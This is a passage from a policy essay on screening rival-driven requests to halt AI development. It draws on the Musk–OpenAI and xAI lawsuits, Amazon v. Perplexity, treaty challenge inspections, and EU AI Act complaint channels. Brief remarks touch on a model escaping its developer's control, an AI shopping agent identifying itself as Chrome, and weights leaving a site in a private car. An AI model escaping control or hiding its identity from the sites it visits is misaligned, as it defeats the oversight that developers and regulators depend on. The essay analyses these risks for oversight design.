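OpenAI consistently said that Musk's lawsuit was about competition. "This has always been about competition," it said after the injunction ruling (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*). It pointed to emails that it said showed Musk had wanted to merge a for-profit OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. At the trial, its lead lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors that it was too late to "gin up something to harm a competitor". Musk told the same jury that the case was very simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity."

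Evidence supports both accounts. A setback for OpenAI would have helped xAI, whose Grok trailed OpenAI's latest model by about five months, according to a May 2026 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI. But Musk had objected to a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, more than five years before he started xAI. He also wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm instead of to himself, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He could easily have believed in his claim and also welcomed the harm it would do to a competitor.

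Musk had already supported a halt outside the courts. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk announced xAI that July, but by the plaintiffs' own account in the OpenAI case, he had started it the same month he signed the letter.

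The timing looks bad, because a pause would have given a new company six months to hire people and buy chips while the leader paused. The letter asked everyone to pause, which normally gives the requester less of an advantage than a one-sided halt. But a limit set at the leader's current level restricts only the leader and its closest followers, so a company with no large model yet can keep working below it.

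Even so, the timing is weak evidence that Musk was insincere. He had warned about advanced AI for years, and the signatories included academics such as Yoshua Bengio who had no competing company to promote. No major laboratory paused in response, so he gained nothing commercially from the letter. Anyone judging a proposed pause could ask who would be free to continue under its terms, which is easier to find out than why someone signed.

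In December 2024 Meta, another competitor, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to block the conversion. It argued that OpenAI should not turn assets it had built up as a charity into private profit. Meta had an obvious commercial interest in making this argument, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had no such interest, shared the two rivals' concern. They let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 only after it accepted conditions, including that its nonprofit would keep control of the new company.

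In April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims that accused Musk of harassing the company, partly through a sham takeover bid, and asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to stop further attacks. She refused to dismiss the counterclaims that August, but the jury in 2026 answered no questions about them. A counterclaim like this could penalize bad faith, but the company filing it would have to prove intent. OpenAI also filed its counterclaims more than a year after Musk first sued, so they can hardly have affected his decision to sue.

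### The verdict of May 2026

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. The Decoder reports that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, not about the allegations themselves. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the judge had given "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who keeps quiet for a few years.

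If the judge had blocked the conversion in March 2025, OpenAI would have waited 440 days because of a claim that later failed. Her order refusing the injunction focused on whether a charitable trust existed, which no one has yet decided, and did not discuss the time limit. Bray warns about this kind of shift.

A time limit is easy to apply because it requires no judgment about motives and little about the merits. It suits a dispute over old promises, where memories fade and investors have relied on the new arrangement. For AI red lines, rejecting a complaint only because it came late would be dangerous, since a model that can escape its developer's control is no safer if a competitor waited three years to complain. A tribunal could instead treat unexplained delay as evidence against the requester's claim of urgency, and still examine the danger.

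### xAI's trade-secrets suit

xAI lost a separate case against OpenAI a month later. It had sued in September 2025, saying that OpenAI recruited its employees to get secrets about Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026. xAI then concentrated on a presentation that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was trying to recruit him. It alleged that OpenAI wanted to know how xAI had developed Grok 4 because its own forthcoming models were struggling to match Grok's reasoning.

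On 15 June Lin dismissed the suit permanently, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge dismisses xAI lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026). She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its staff knew he might have done so. She did not want to make employers liable for the routine practice of asking candidates about their previous work. OpenAI said Li had never worked for it and called the suit part of a "campaign of harassment". Konduparty (2026) reports that xAI is continuing a separate case against Li, who denies wrongdoing.

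The two lawsuits are only a rough test, but they suggest that a rival's motive is a poor guide to the strength of its claim. Musk controlled the plaintiff in one and was the main plaintiff in the other, and OpenAI was the main target of both, so the commercial motive was much the same. But one judge thought the charity claim serious enough to offer an early trial, while another thought xAI could not fix its trade-secrets claim even with a third attempt.

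Lin's dismissal shows how screening can protect a target, but screening may also block a valid claim. Evidence of what OpenAI's recruiters knew would mostly be in OpenAI's own messages, and a company whose secrets had been stolen might not be able to describe the theft without seeing those messages.

*OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI also asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees for the failed suit. American trade-secrets law allows such awards against a company that sued in bad faith. An award would be one of the few penalties for bad faith in a dispute between AI companies, but it would be tiny relative to xAI's value, which was reportedly about $250 billion when Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026.

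### What the rivals learned

Discovery, the compelled exchange of documents before an American trial, is one reason a rival might sue even if it expects to lose. The Musk trial made emails, diary entries and text messages public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. This came out while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, when its reputation mattered a great deal.

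Most of these revelations concerned people and money, so they would not have helped a competitor's engineers much. Gonzalez Rogers had also made clear that she did not want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI. In a trial over a red line, however, the court would have to examine how the developer trained the model and the results of its tests.

The company requesting a halt can also lose secrets. Musk seemed to admit on the witness stand that xAI "partly" trains its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Ostrovsky considers this a blow to xAI's credibility and sees no indication that other leading Western laboratories do the same. In the payoff example, the rival with a weak claim gained information worth $20 million. If it instead expected to reveal information worth $10 million more than what it learned, the value of its request would fall from $105 million to $75 million.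 If it also had to pay full compensation, the value would fall from $15 million to minus $15 million, and the rival would not file.

American judges can issue protective orders that limit what a rival sees, often restricting the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and experts. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that kept a software company's trade secrets from its competitor's in-house lawyer. He advised his employer on competitive matters, and the court thought he might use the secrets without meaning to. Such an order could let a tribunal examine an AI model without showing it to the company that complained.

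Secrecy can also hurt the target. Musk's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over the agreement that put ChatGPT into the iPhone. It settled with Apple in September 2026 but kept its antitrust claims against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reports that OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement terms because they might undermine those claims. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the judge refused. If a tribunal hears secret evidence for halting an AI program, the developer may be unable to answer it, so someone independent would have to test it on the developer's behalf.

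### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon won the kind of order Musk had failed to get, but lost it before it took effect. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, and sued in November 2025 after Perplexity refused. Amazon complained that it could not tell the software from a human shopper because Comet identified itself to websites as Google's Chrome browser.

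Perplexity said Amazon was trying to suppress a competing AI product that undermined Amazon's advertising and its efforts to sell customers more, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). That motive is plausible, since Amazon's advertising business took in $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and companies will pay less to advertise to software. But Amazon also had security concerns, and these had outside support. In October 2025 researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, had published several vulnerabilities in Perplexity's Comet browser.

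Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She thought Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law, because Comet entered accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's. She found irreparable harm because Perplexity intended to continue. Perplexity argued that a ban would take away its "first-mover advantage" in AI shopping, but she gave this little weight, reasoning that a company deserves little protection from losing the benefits of illegal conduct.

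Most of this reasoning depends on the judge's prediction that the conduct was illegal. If that prediction is wrong, the target's losses deserve full weight and much of the requester's harm disappears. McCarthy (2026) calls her treatment of the other factors "thin and largely circular" in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. She had found the legal question close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). In the same federal district, Gonzalez Rogers had refused Musk a halt because his claim was a toss-up. A small difference in how a judge rates an uncertain claim can therefore decide whether a company has to stop.

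Perplexity asked Chesney to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, based on Perplexity's market value. She required no bond, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). The ban would not have destroyed the whole company, and Perplexity had not provided enough information to calculate what losing access to Amazon accounts alone would cost. A smaller request backed by good evidence might have won Perplexity some security.

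A short delay protected Perplexity. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Chesney suspended her own order for seven days so that the company could go to the Ninth Circuit, which then paused the order for the whole appeal. Otherwise the ban could have lasted almost five months, and Perplexity would have had to destroy the Amazon customer data it had collected, which a later victory could not have restored. A similar pause would suit many orders to halt an AI program, unless the requester could show that the harm might happen within those few days.

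On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction, reasoning that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions, but the browser on the user's own computer contacts Amazon. The court therefore concluded that it is the user who gains access, with the assistant as a tool, "however advanced". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using such tools. They thought the remaining factors favoured Perplexity too, and wrote that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

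Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon's ban aimed to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). But Amazon lost because of how Comet works and what the hacking law covers, so a plaintiff with no products to sell would have lost on the same ground. The judges left other legal claims open, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service.

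On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, and on 21 September Amazon filed a new version of its complaint that relies on contract law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. No court has ruled on that accusation, but the August decision depended on a technical description of what Perplexity's servers do, so an error in that description could matter a great deal. Judges asked to halt an AI program would depend even more on the developer's description of its own system, and would need someone able to check it.

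The same day, Amazon confirmed that it had blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, from its store. This suggests that Amazon objects to outside shopping agents in general, not only to one start-up's, though its advertising income gives it a reason to. Amazon could block Muse without a judge's permission because the agent had to go through Amazon's website. A company that fears what a competitor is training in the competitor's own data centre cannot block it this way, and would have to persuade a court or regulator to act.

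## Inspection requests under the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties

A government that suspects another of hiding weapons has the same difficulty as a company that fears what a competitor is training, because most of the evidence is on the suspect's premises. The chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties address this by letting a government request an international inspection of a site in another country. Neither treaty requires an interim halt to work at the site while the dispute continues.

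The design problem is similar, though. An unfounded request can burden the target and expose its secrets, but if the accusation is true, inspectors need to arrive quickly. Both treaties therefore contain filters against abusive requests.

### Twelve hours to stop a chemical inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit sites that member states have declared. Under Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*), any member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in another member's territory, declared or not.

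Members must not make unfounded requests and must supply the information that caused their concern, but these requirements are easy to meet. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarizes a workshop where 28 experts discussed a hypothetical inspection stage by stage. They noted that the convention sets no standard of evidence and that the requester need not reveal its sources.

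The OPCW's Director-General checks that the request contains the required details and gives the target at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if three quarters of all its members consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". Neither the requester nor the target can take part in the decision.

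The threshold is a share of all members, not just those voting, so 31 states have to vote against the inspection to block it, and an absent state in effect votes for it. Tucker points out that many delegates worked in Brussels and might not reach The Hague or get instructions from their governments in time. He considers a vote to block an inspection extremely unlikely.

Once the inspectors have reported, the council returns to the request and considers whether the target broke the convention, whether the request was within the convention's scope, and whether the requester abused its right to ask. According to Tucker, a finding of abuse needs a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes. The council must then examine whether the requester should bear any of the inspection's "financial implications". That phrase could cover a factory's lost production as well as the inspectors' air fares, but the council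 has never had to decide, and it is not obliged to charge the requester.

In the payoff expression, s (the chance that an early check rejects the request) is therefore close to zero, and f (the requester's penalty if the request was wrong) is small and uncertain. The council could not find that a state had abused the procedure if 14 members reliably sided with it.

### Thirty votes to start a nuclear one

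The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would forbid all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force, because all 44 states listed in an annex must first ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its filters for inspection requests, set out in Article IV (CTBTO, 2023), have therefore never been applied to a real request.

A country requesting an inspection under the test ban treaty needs technical evidence. It can use data from a worldwide network that monitors the ground, sea and air for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. It can also use data from its own satellites and sensors. Some negotiators opposed allowing this second source because rich countries have far more of it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, which sets out the American government's reading of the text. The United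 States insisted, and the others eventually agreed.

The monitoring network makes this a much better filter than a mere duty to avoid unfounded requests. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) says the monitoring network can reliably detect all but the smallest nuclear tests. If a government falsely reports an explosion, other states can check the claim against data that neither side produced. Nobody operates a comparable network for AI training runs, so a council judging an accusation about an unreleased model would depend much more on what the two rivals told it.

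The Director-General must also immediately ask the target for an explanation, which it has to give within 72 hours, and the council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the inspection request. According to the American analysis, this was a compromise between states that wanted the council to wait for a formal report on the target's answer and states that feared short-lived traces of an explosion would disappear in the meantime. Under the final text, if the target stalls, the council may approve an inspection that a prompt answer could have prevented. A tribunal considering an urgent AI halt could use the same deadline structure, since it lets the target reply without letting it delay the decision.

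The test ban treaty's council would have 51 members, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, and an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of them vote for it. The inspectors must then arrive within six days of the request. They report on their progress within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes to end it. Inspections normally last up to 60 days, and the inspectors need a majority's approval to stay for up to 70 more or to drill for radioactive samples.

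The treaty is also more specific than the Chemical Weapons Convention about abusive requesters. If the council refuses or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it must decide whether to do one or more of the following:

- make the requester pay for the preparations that the treaty's staff had made
- suspend the requester's right to ask for inspections
- suspend the requester's right to sit on the council

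According to the American analysis, the council can impose these penalties without the approval of the full membership. The payment would hardly trouble a large state, since it covers only the staff's preparations and none of the target's losses. Losing the right to make requests is a better deterrent, because it matters most to a state that expects to use the procedure often. But the suspended state's next suspicion may be correct, and the state could also ask an ally to file the request instead.

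### Proceed unless stopped, or stop unless approved

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote against it, while the test ban treaty requires enough members to vote for it. Diplomats negotiating the test ban called the first rule a "red light" and the second a "green light". Some of the states that favoured a green light wanted a two-thirds majority, which would have been 34 of the 51 members, but the negotiators settled on 30.

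To compare the rules, suppose a 51-member council used each of them. The requester and the target sit on the council but do not vote, which leaves 49 votes. Under the red-light rule, 39 members, or three quarters of the full council, would have to vote against the inspection to stop it.

| For | Against | Abstaining or absent | Red light: stopped by 39 votes against | Green light: needs 30 votes for |
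|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 4 | 12 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 20 | 12 | 17 | Goes ahead | Does not happen |
| 5 | 32 | 12 | Goes ahead | Does not happen |
| 2 | 41 | 6 | Does not happen | Does not happen |

The two defaults fail in different ways. In the third row, almost two thirds of the voters think the request is bad, but the inspection still goes ahead under the red-light rule. In the second row, more states support the inspection than oppose it, but it is blocked under the green-light rule because 17 took neither side. To block an inspection under that rule, a powerful target would need only 20 of the 49 to abstain or stay at home, and small countries that depend on it for trade or weapons might well do so. Under the red-light rule, a requester needs only 11 members that will not vote against the request.

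Under the Leubsdorf–Posner rule, whether an inspection should need positive approval depends on the relative harm of wrongly allowing it and wrongly blocking it. A chemical challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the target agrees to more, so an unjustified one does limited harm. A nuclear inspection could last 130 days, so it makes sense to require positive approval for it. A halt to a large AI program could easily do more harm than either inspection.

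The defaults also suit how long the evidence lasts. An underground nuclear explosion leaves damage that nobody can remove in six days, whereas staff at a chemical plant can move barrels overnight. Digital evidence is even easier to remove. An AI treaty could therefore let a brief visit by experts go ahead unless the council stopped it, and require approval before anyone halted the work. Governments would cast the votes, though, and they may care more about their relations with the requester or the target than about the evidence.

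### Managed access

Both treaties let the target protect secrets that have nothing to do with the suspected violation. The usual method is managed access, in which the inspectors and the target negotiate how much the inspectors can see. For example, one inspector might walk through a pilot plant to confirm that it contains no weapons while the rest of the team waits at the door. Britain tested such methods in trial inspections of its own government sites and concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow inspectors some form of access.

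Tucker describes how a target can limit what chemical analysis reveals. The inspectors' equipment can run software that hides part of each result, with five levels of secrecy. At the highest level, it reports only whether a sample contains one of the chemicals the convention controls most strictly, not which one. The chemist then cannot tell whether the match is exact, or even whether the machine is working properly. The software also ignores chemicals not on the convention's lists, so it would miss a new nerve agent. Workshop participants preferred to let the target watch an ordinary analysis.

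An AI developer might similarly offer inspectors an automated test with a yes-or-no result. The inspectors would need a way to check the test, such as first running it on a model they know to be dangerous.

Another technique is to let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. In the workshop's hypothetical case, the target offered access to 5 of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory. If one room hid a violation, the inspectors would have a one-in-three chance of picking it. If three did, the chance of picking at least one would be about 74 percent. Random selection works best for places that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as rows of storage bunkers. For a laboratory, several experts thought the team should walk past all 15 rooms with the doors open and then choose five. Sampling an AI company's training runs at random would have the same problem, because the dangerous run is unlikely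 to look like the rest.

The target can also gain time. It must let the inspectors reach the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing but can wait until 108 hours after landing to let them inside. In the meantime, the inspectors may search vehicles leaving the site, but not private cars. This exemption would matter more for AI than for chemical weapons, because a private car could carry a model's weights but not tonnes of nerve agent.

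The requester's own observer has the strongest motive to collect secrets. Both treaties let the requester send one if the target agrees, and the inspectors record any refusal in their report. In one British trial inspection, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined him to a small room, so he called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. The target in a real inspection would also have to choose between leaking secrets and looking guilty. An AI treaty would do better to exclude observers who work for a rival government or company.

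### Why nobody has asked

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No request has become public since then. So no state has used the procedure to harm a rival or to catch a violator.

The filters probably do not explain this. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) recounts that Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross asked why a government with such specific intelligence had not requested a challenge inspection. Such a government is unlikely to have feared the vote, because Syria's allies would have needed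 31 votes within 12 hours to block the inspection.

Fear of retaliation is a more plausible reason. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but had not requested an inspection. Tucker lists the risk of a retaliatory request among the things a government would consider. Milder procedures have already produced this kind of response. On 5 October 2021 Britain, acting for 45 countries, used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The countries gave Russia ten days to answer, according to *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (Quinn, 2021). The Russian Foreign Ministry (2021) says it made its own diplomatic demand two days later.

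The payoff expression left out retaliation. Suppose a rival expects to gain $105 million from a request, as in the earlier example without filters, but there is an even chance the target will respond with a request that costs the rival $250 million. The expected cost of retaliation is $125 million, so the rival would lose $20 million on average and does not file. A country with no AI industry has little for anyone to inspect, so it can still file with little risk. Retaliation therefore deters competitors in particular, as a filter against rivals should.

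Unfortunately, it deters a competitor with a good claim as much as one with a weak one. If the two leading AI powers were both crossing a red line, each would have a strong reason not to report the other.

A government may also fear looking foolish if inspectors find nothing. Tucker's experts thought that inspectors were unlikely to find filled chemical shells, because a guilty state would refuse them entry, but warned that people would expect the first challenge inspection to expose a clear violation. Suppose a requester is 80 percent sure that a site is making weapons, and inspectors would find proof at such a site only 30 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the requester should still be about 74 percent sure. But the target would announce that the inspectors had cleared it, and many people would believe that.

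The OPCW has done much of the remaining work by easier means. It says that it has instead carried out special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In 2018, for example, Britain asked its experts to identify the nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. Britain could invite them to its own territory without Russia's permission. This works when a weapon has been used and has left traces in the victim's country, but it does not show what is happening inside a secret factory.

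A member can also ask the council to obtain an explanation from another state, which has ten days to provide one. In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine, a rare toxin. The British *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* argued that only Russia had the means, motive and opportunity. Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026) reports that Russia had "categorically rejected" the accusation.

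According to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), the five states formally asked for clarification on 5 March, Russia responded on 13 March, and France sent a further letter on 4 May. If an explanation does not satisfy the requester, the council can have experts examine the available information, and the requester can ask for a special session. None of these steps sends inspectors to a site. But a visit to the prison two years after the death would probably have found little, so the five states likely gave up little by choosing this route.

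Russia, for its part, accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals on the battlefield and expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027, according to *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

Successful deterrence cannot be the main reason for the lack of requests, because members have kept accusing one another of cheating, and OPCW investigators have found Syria responsible for several chemical attacks carried out after it joined the chemical weapons treaty. The threat of inspection may have discouraged some large secret factories, though a success of this kind would leave no evidence. Tucker's experts thought that disuse was weakening the deterrent.

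The risks of retaliation and embarrassment seem to matter most when a country suspects secret production in an unfriendly state, where the easier alternatives to an inspection request help least. An unreleased AI model is much more like secret production than like the Salisbury poisoning.

Disuse also makes the next request harder. Workshop participants would have liked one or two challenge inspections a year, so that asking for one would no longer be a dramatic accusation. Instead, hundreds of routine inspections had made a challenge inspection seem even more exceptional. As of May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had also not told it where inspectors could enter the country, and 20 had not given it usable information about visas. If an AI inspectorate went unused for decades, its methods would also be obsolete.

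### UN inspections in Iraq

The fear that inspectors might serve a rival's intelligence agencies has a basis in the inspections of Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission had few specialists and little surveillance equipment of its own, so it borrowed both from governments, mainly the United States. American U-2 spy planes, for instance, photographed Iraq on its behalf.

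In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover to spy on the Iraqi military for three years. The inspectors had a radio system that transmitted pictures from cameras at suspected weapons sites. Without telling UNSCOM, American technicians had hidden equipment in that system to intercept military communications. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it for four days, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

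Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and this was partly true. But it had also been hiding things from them, and it denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995, four years after inspections began. A target can therefore be right that a rival is exploiting an inspection and still be guilty of the violation.

The Security Council had imposed these inspections on a defeated country, so the episode did not involve an abusive treaty request. Still, none of the filters in the two treaties would have caught the abuse. The commission's purpose was legitimate and most of its inspectors were doing their jobs, but the abuse came from people and equipment that a government with its own aims had supplied.

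When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, it made the new inspectors UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. The chemical weapons inspectors are also employees of their organization, the OPCW, and Tucker reports that it cannot hire outside experts for a challenge inspection. This independence limits the skills available to inspectors. In a trial inspection in Brazil, none of the inspectors spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 percent of what they heard. The OPCW also did not recruit specialists in examining computers.

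That drawback would be greater for AI. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, so a borrowed expert might come from the target's closest competitor. A permanent inspectorate would have to pay well enough to hire its own experts, and would probably need to restrict which companies they could join afterwards.

### Russia's biological weapons complaint

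A request can also serve as propaganda even when it has almost no chance of success. Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had openly funded laboratories there and said they worked on public health and on securing dangerous germs. The UN's disarmament office said it knew of no such programme.

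The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can ask for a meeting of all members or complain to the Security Council. Russia did both in 2022. The meeting, held in Geneva in September, ended without agreement. In October, Russia became the first country to use the complaint procedure, and asked the Security Council to set up a commission of its 15 members to investigate.

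In the Security Council vote on 2 November, Russia and China supported the proposal; the United States, Britain and France opposed it; and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so the proposal would have failed even if nobody had voted against it. This is a green-light rule, with the veto as an extra protection for powerful targets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's default, three votes against and ten abstentions would have been far too few to stop an inspection.

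The vote prevented the investigation, but Russia still got publicity. It had already repeated its accusation at an international conference and in several Security Council debates, and it could present the three votes against as proof that the West had something to hide. In the payoff expression, a request that is certain to be rejected is worth minus $5 million, the cost of filing it. If filing also brings $10 million worth of publicity even when the request fails, it is worth $5 million. Better screening cannot change that, because screening is already perfect in this example.

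It is hard to prove whether Russian officials believed the accusation, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no penalty for a false one. The test ban treaty's suspensions would suit such a case better than a fine, because they would deny the accuser a forum. But the council would first have to find the request frivolous or abusive, and in this case ten of the 15 governments abstained on whether to investigate.

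Credible inspectors might have helped the accused more than any penalty on the accuser. UN officials told the Security Council that they had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate Russia's claims, so no neutral expert could visit the laboratories and report what was in them. An AI developer falsely accused over an unreleased model would be in the same position, because it could publish its own tests but its rivals would have little reason to believe them.

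## Who can ask for an AI halt, in law and in a draft treaty

An AI company cannot order a competitor to stop work, so it has to persuade someone who can. In the European Union, that is the European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test these models and require changes. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

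### Complaints from companies that use a model

Article 89 of the Act gives "downstream providers" the right to complain about a model's developer. The definition, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*, covers any company that offers an AI system with a model built into it, even if the model is its own. Read literally, it includes nearly every large AI developer. The European Commission describes the complaint channel more narrowly, as one for companies whose system contains another provider's model. Even under that description, a competitor could qualify by building the target's model into one of its own products.

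The complaint must state the facts, the rule involved and the reasons for thinking the developer broke it. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) adds that complainants must identify themselves and explain why they qualify. These instructions mention no penalty for an unfounded complaint, and they don't require complainants to disclose when they learned of the problem or who is paying for the complaint. American law requires both disclosures when a drug company petitions against a generic.

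The channel covers only developers that have put a model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A rival could therefore try to get a product withdrawn this way, but probably could not stop a training run.

The channel also excludes some of the people least likely to abuse it. A research charity that offers no AI system is not a downstream provider, so it has no formal right to complain, while a competitor with a suitable product does. The charity can still write to the Commission, but the Commission's public complaint form cannot be used for complaints about the rules for general-purpose models. American patent law favours competitors in a similar way.

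### Alerts from independent experts

The charity could also take its evidence to the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 experts that advises the Commission. Article 90, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, lets the panel send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission then decides whether to investigate.

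The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel to approve an alert, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one if the contract could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests.

A competitor has no right to demand an alert, so it would have to convince experts who gain nothing from the halt. If at least three panel members ask for a hearing with outside stakeholders, the chair can have one organized, and the Commission publishes the names of the participants and the hearing's conclusions. Members can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from the developer if a third of the panel supports the request. Only the members working on the matter see those documents, so a competitor that had prompted the inquiry would learn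 very little.

The independence rule applies only during an expert's two-year term, so someone who has studied a developer's files can join its competitor afterwards. The duty of confidentiality continues, but a breach would be hard to prove.

### How the Commission's discretion filters complaints

A complaint or an alert does not stop anything by itself. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can talk to the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Denmark's assurance about its bridge similarly made a halt unnecessary.

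A more recent power is closer to an interim halt. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The power took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

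This regulation sets no time limit for an interim measure and does not require the Commission to weigh the developer's losses, although general EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate. It also gives the developer access to the Commission's file only after the preliminary findings, which come later than an interim measure. A developer could therefore have to contest a halt without seeing the evidence for it, even if a competitor supplied that evidence.

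The Commission can check a competitor's claims itself. It can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own staff have, including the weights and source code, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. It can also appoint outside experts. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to the experts.

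The complainant sees none of this material. Its main right is to comment before the Commission closes proceedings that began with its complaint. The documents it submits, however, can go to the target's outside lawyers and technical experts. A rival that complains to learn secrets would therefore mostly give information away.

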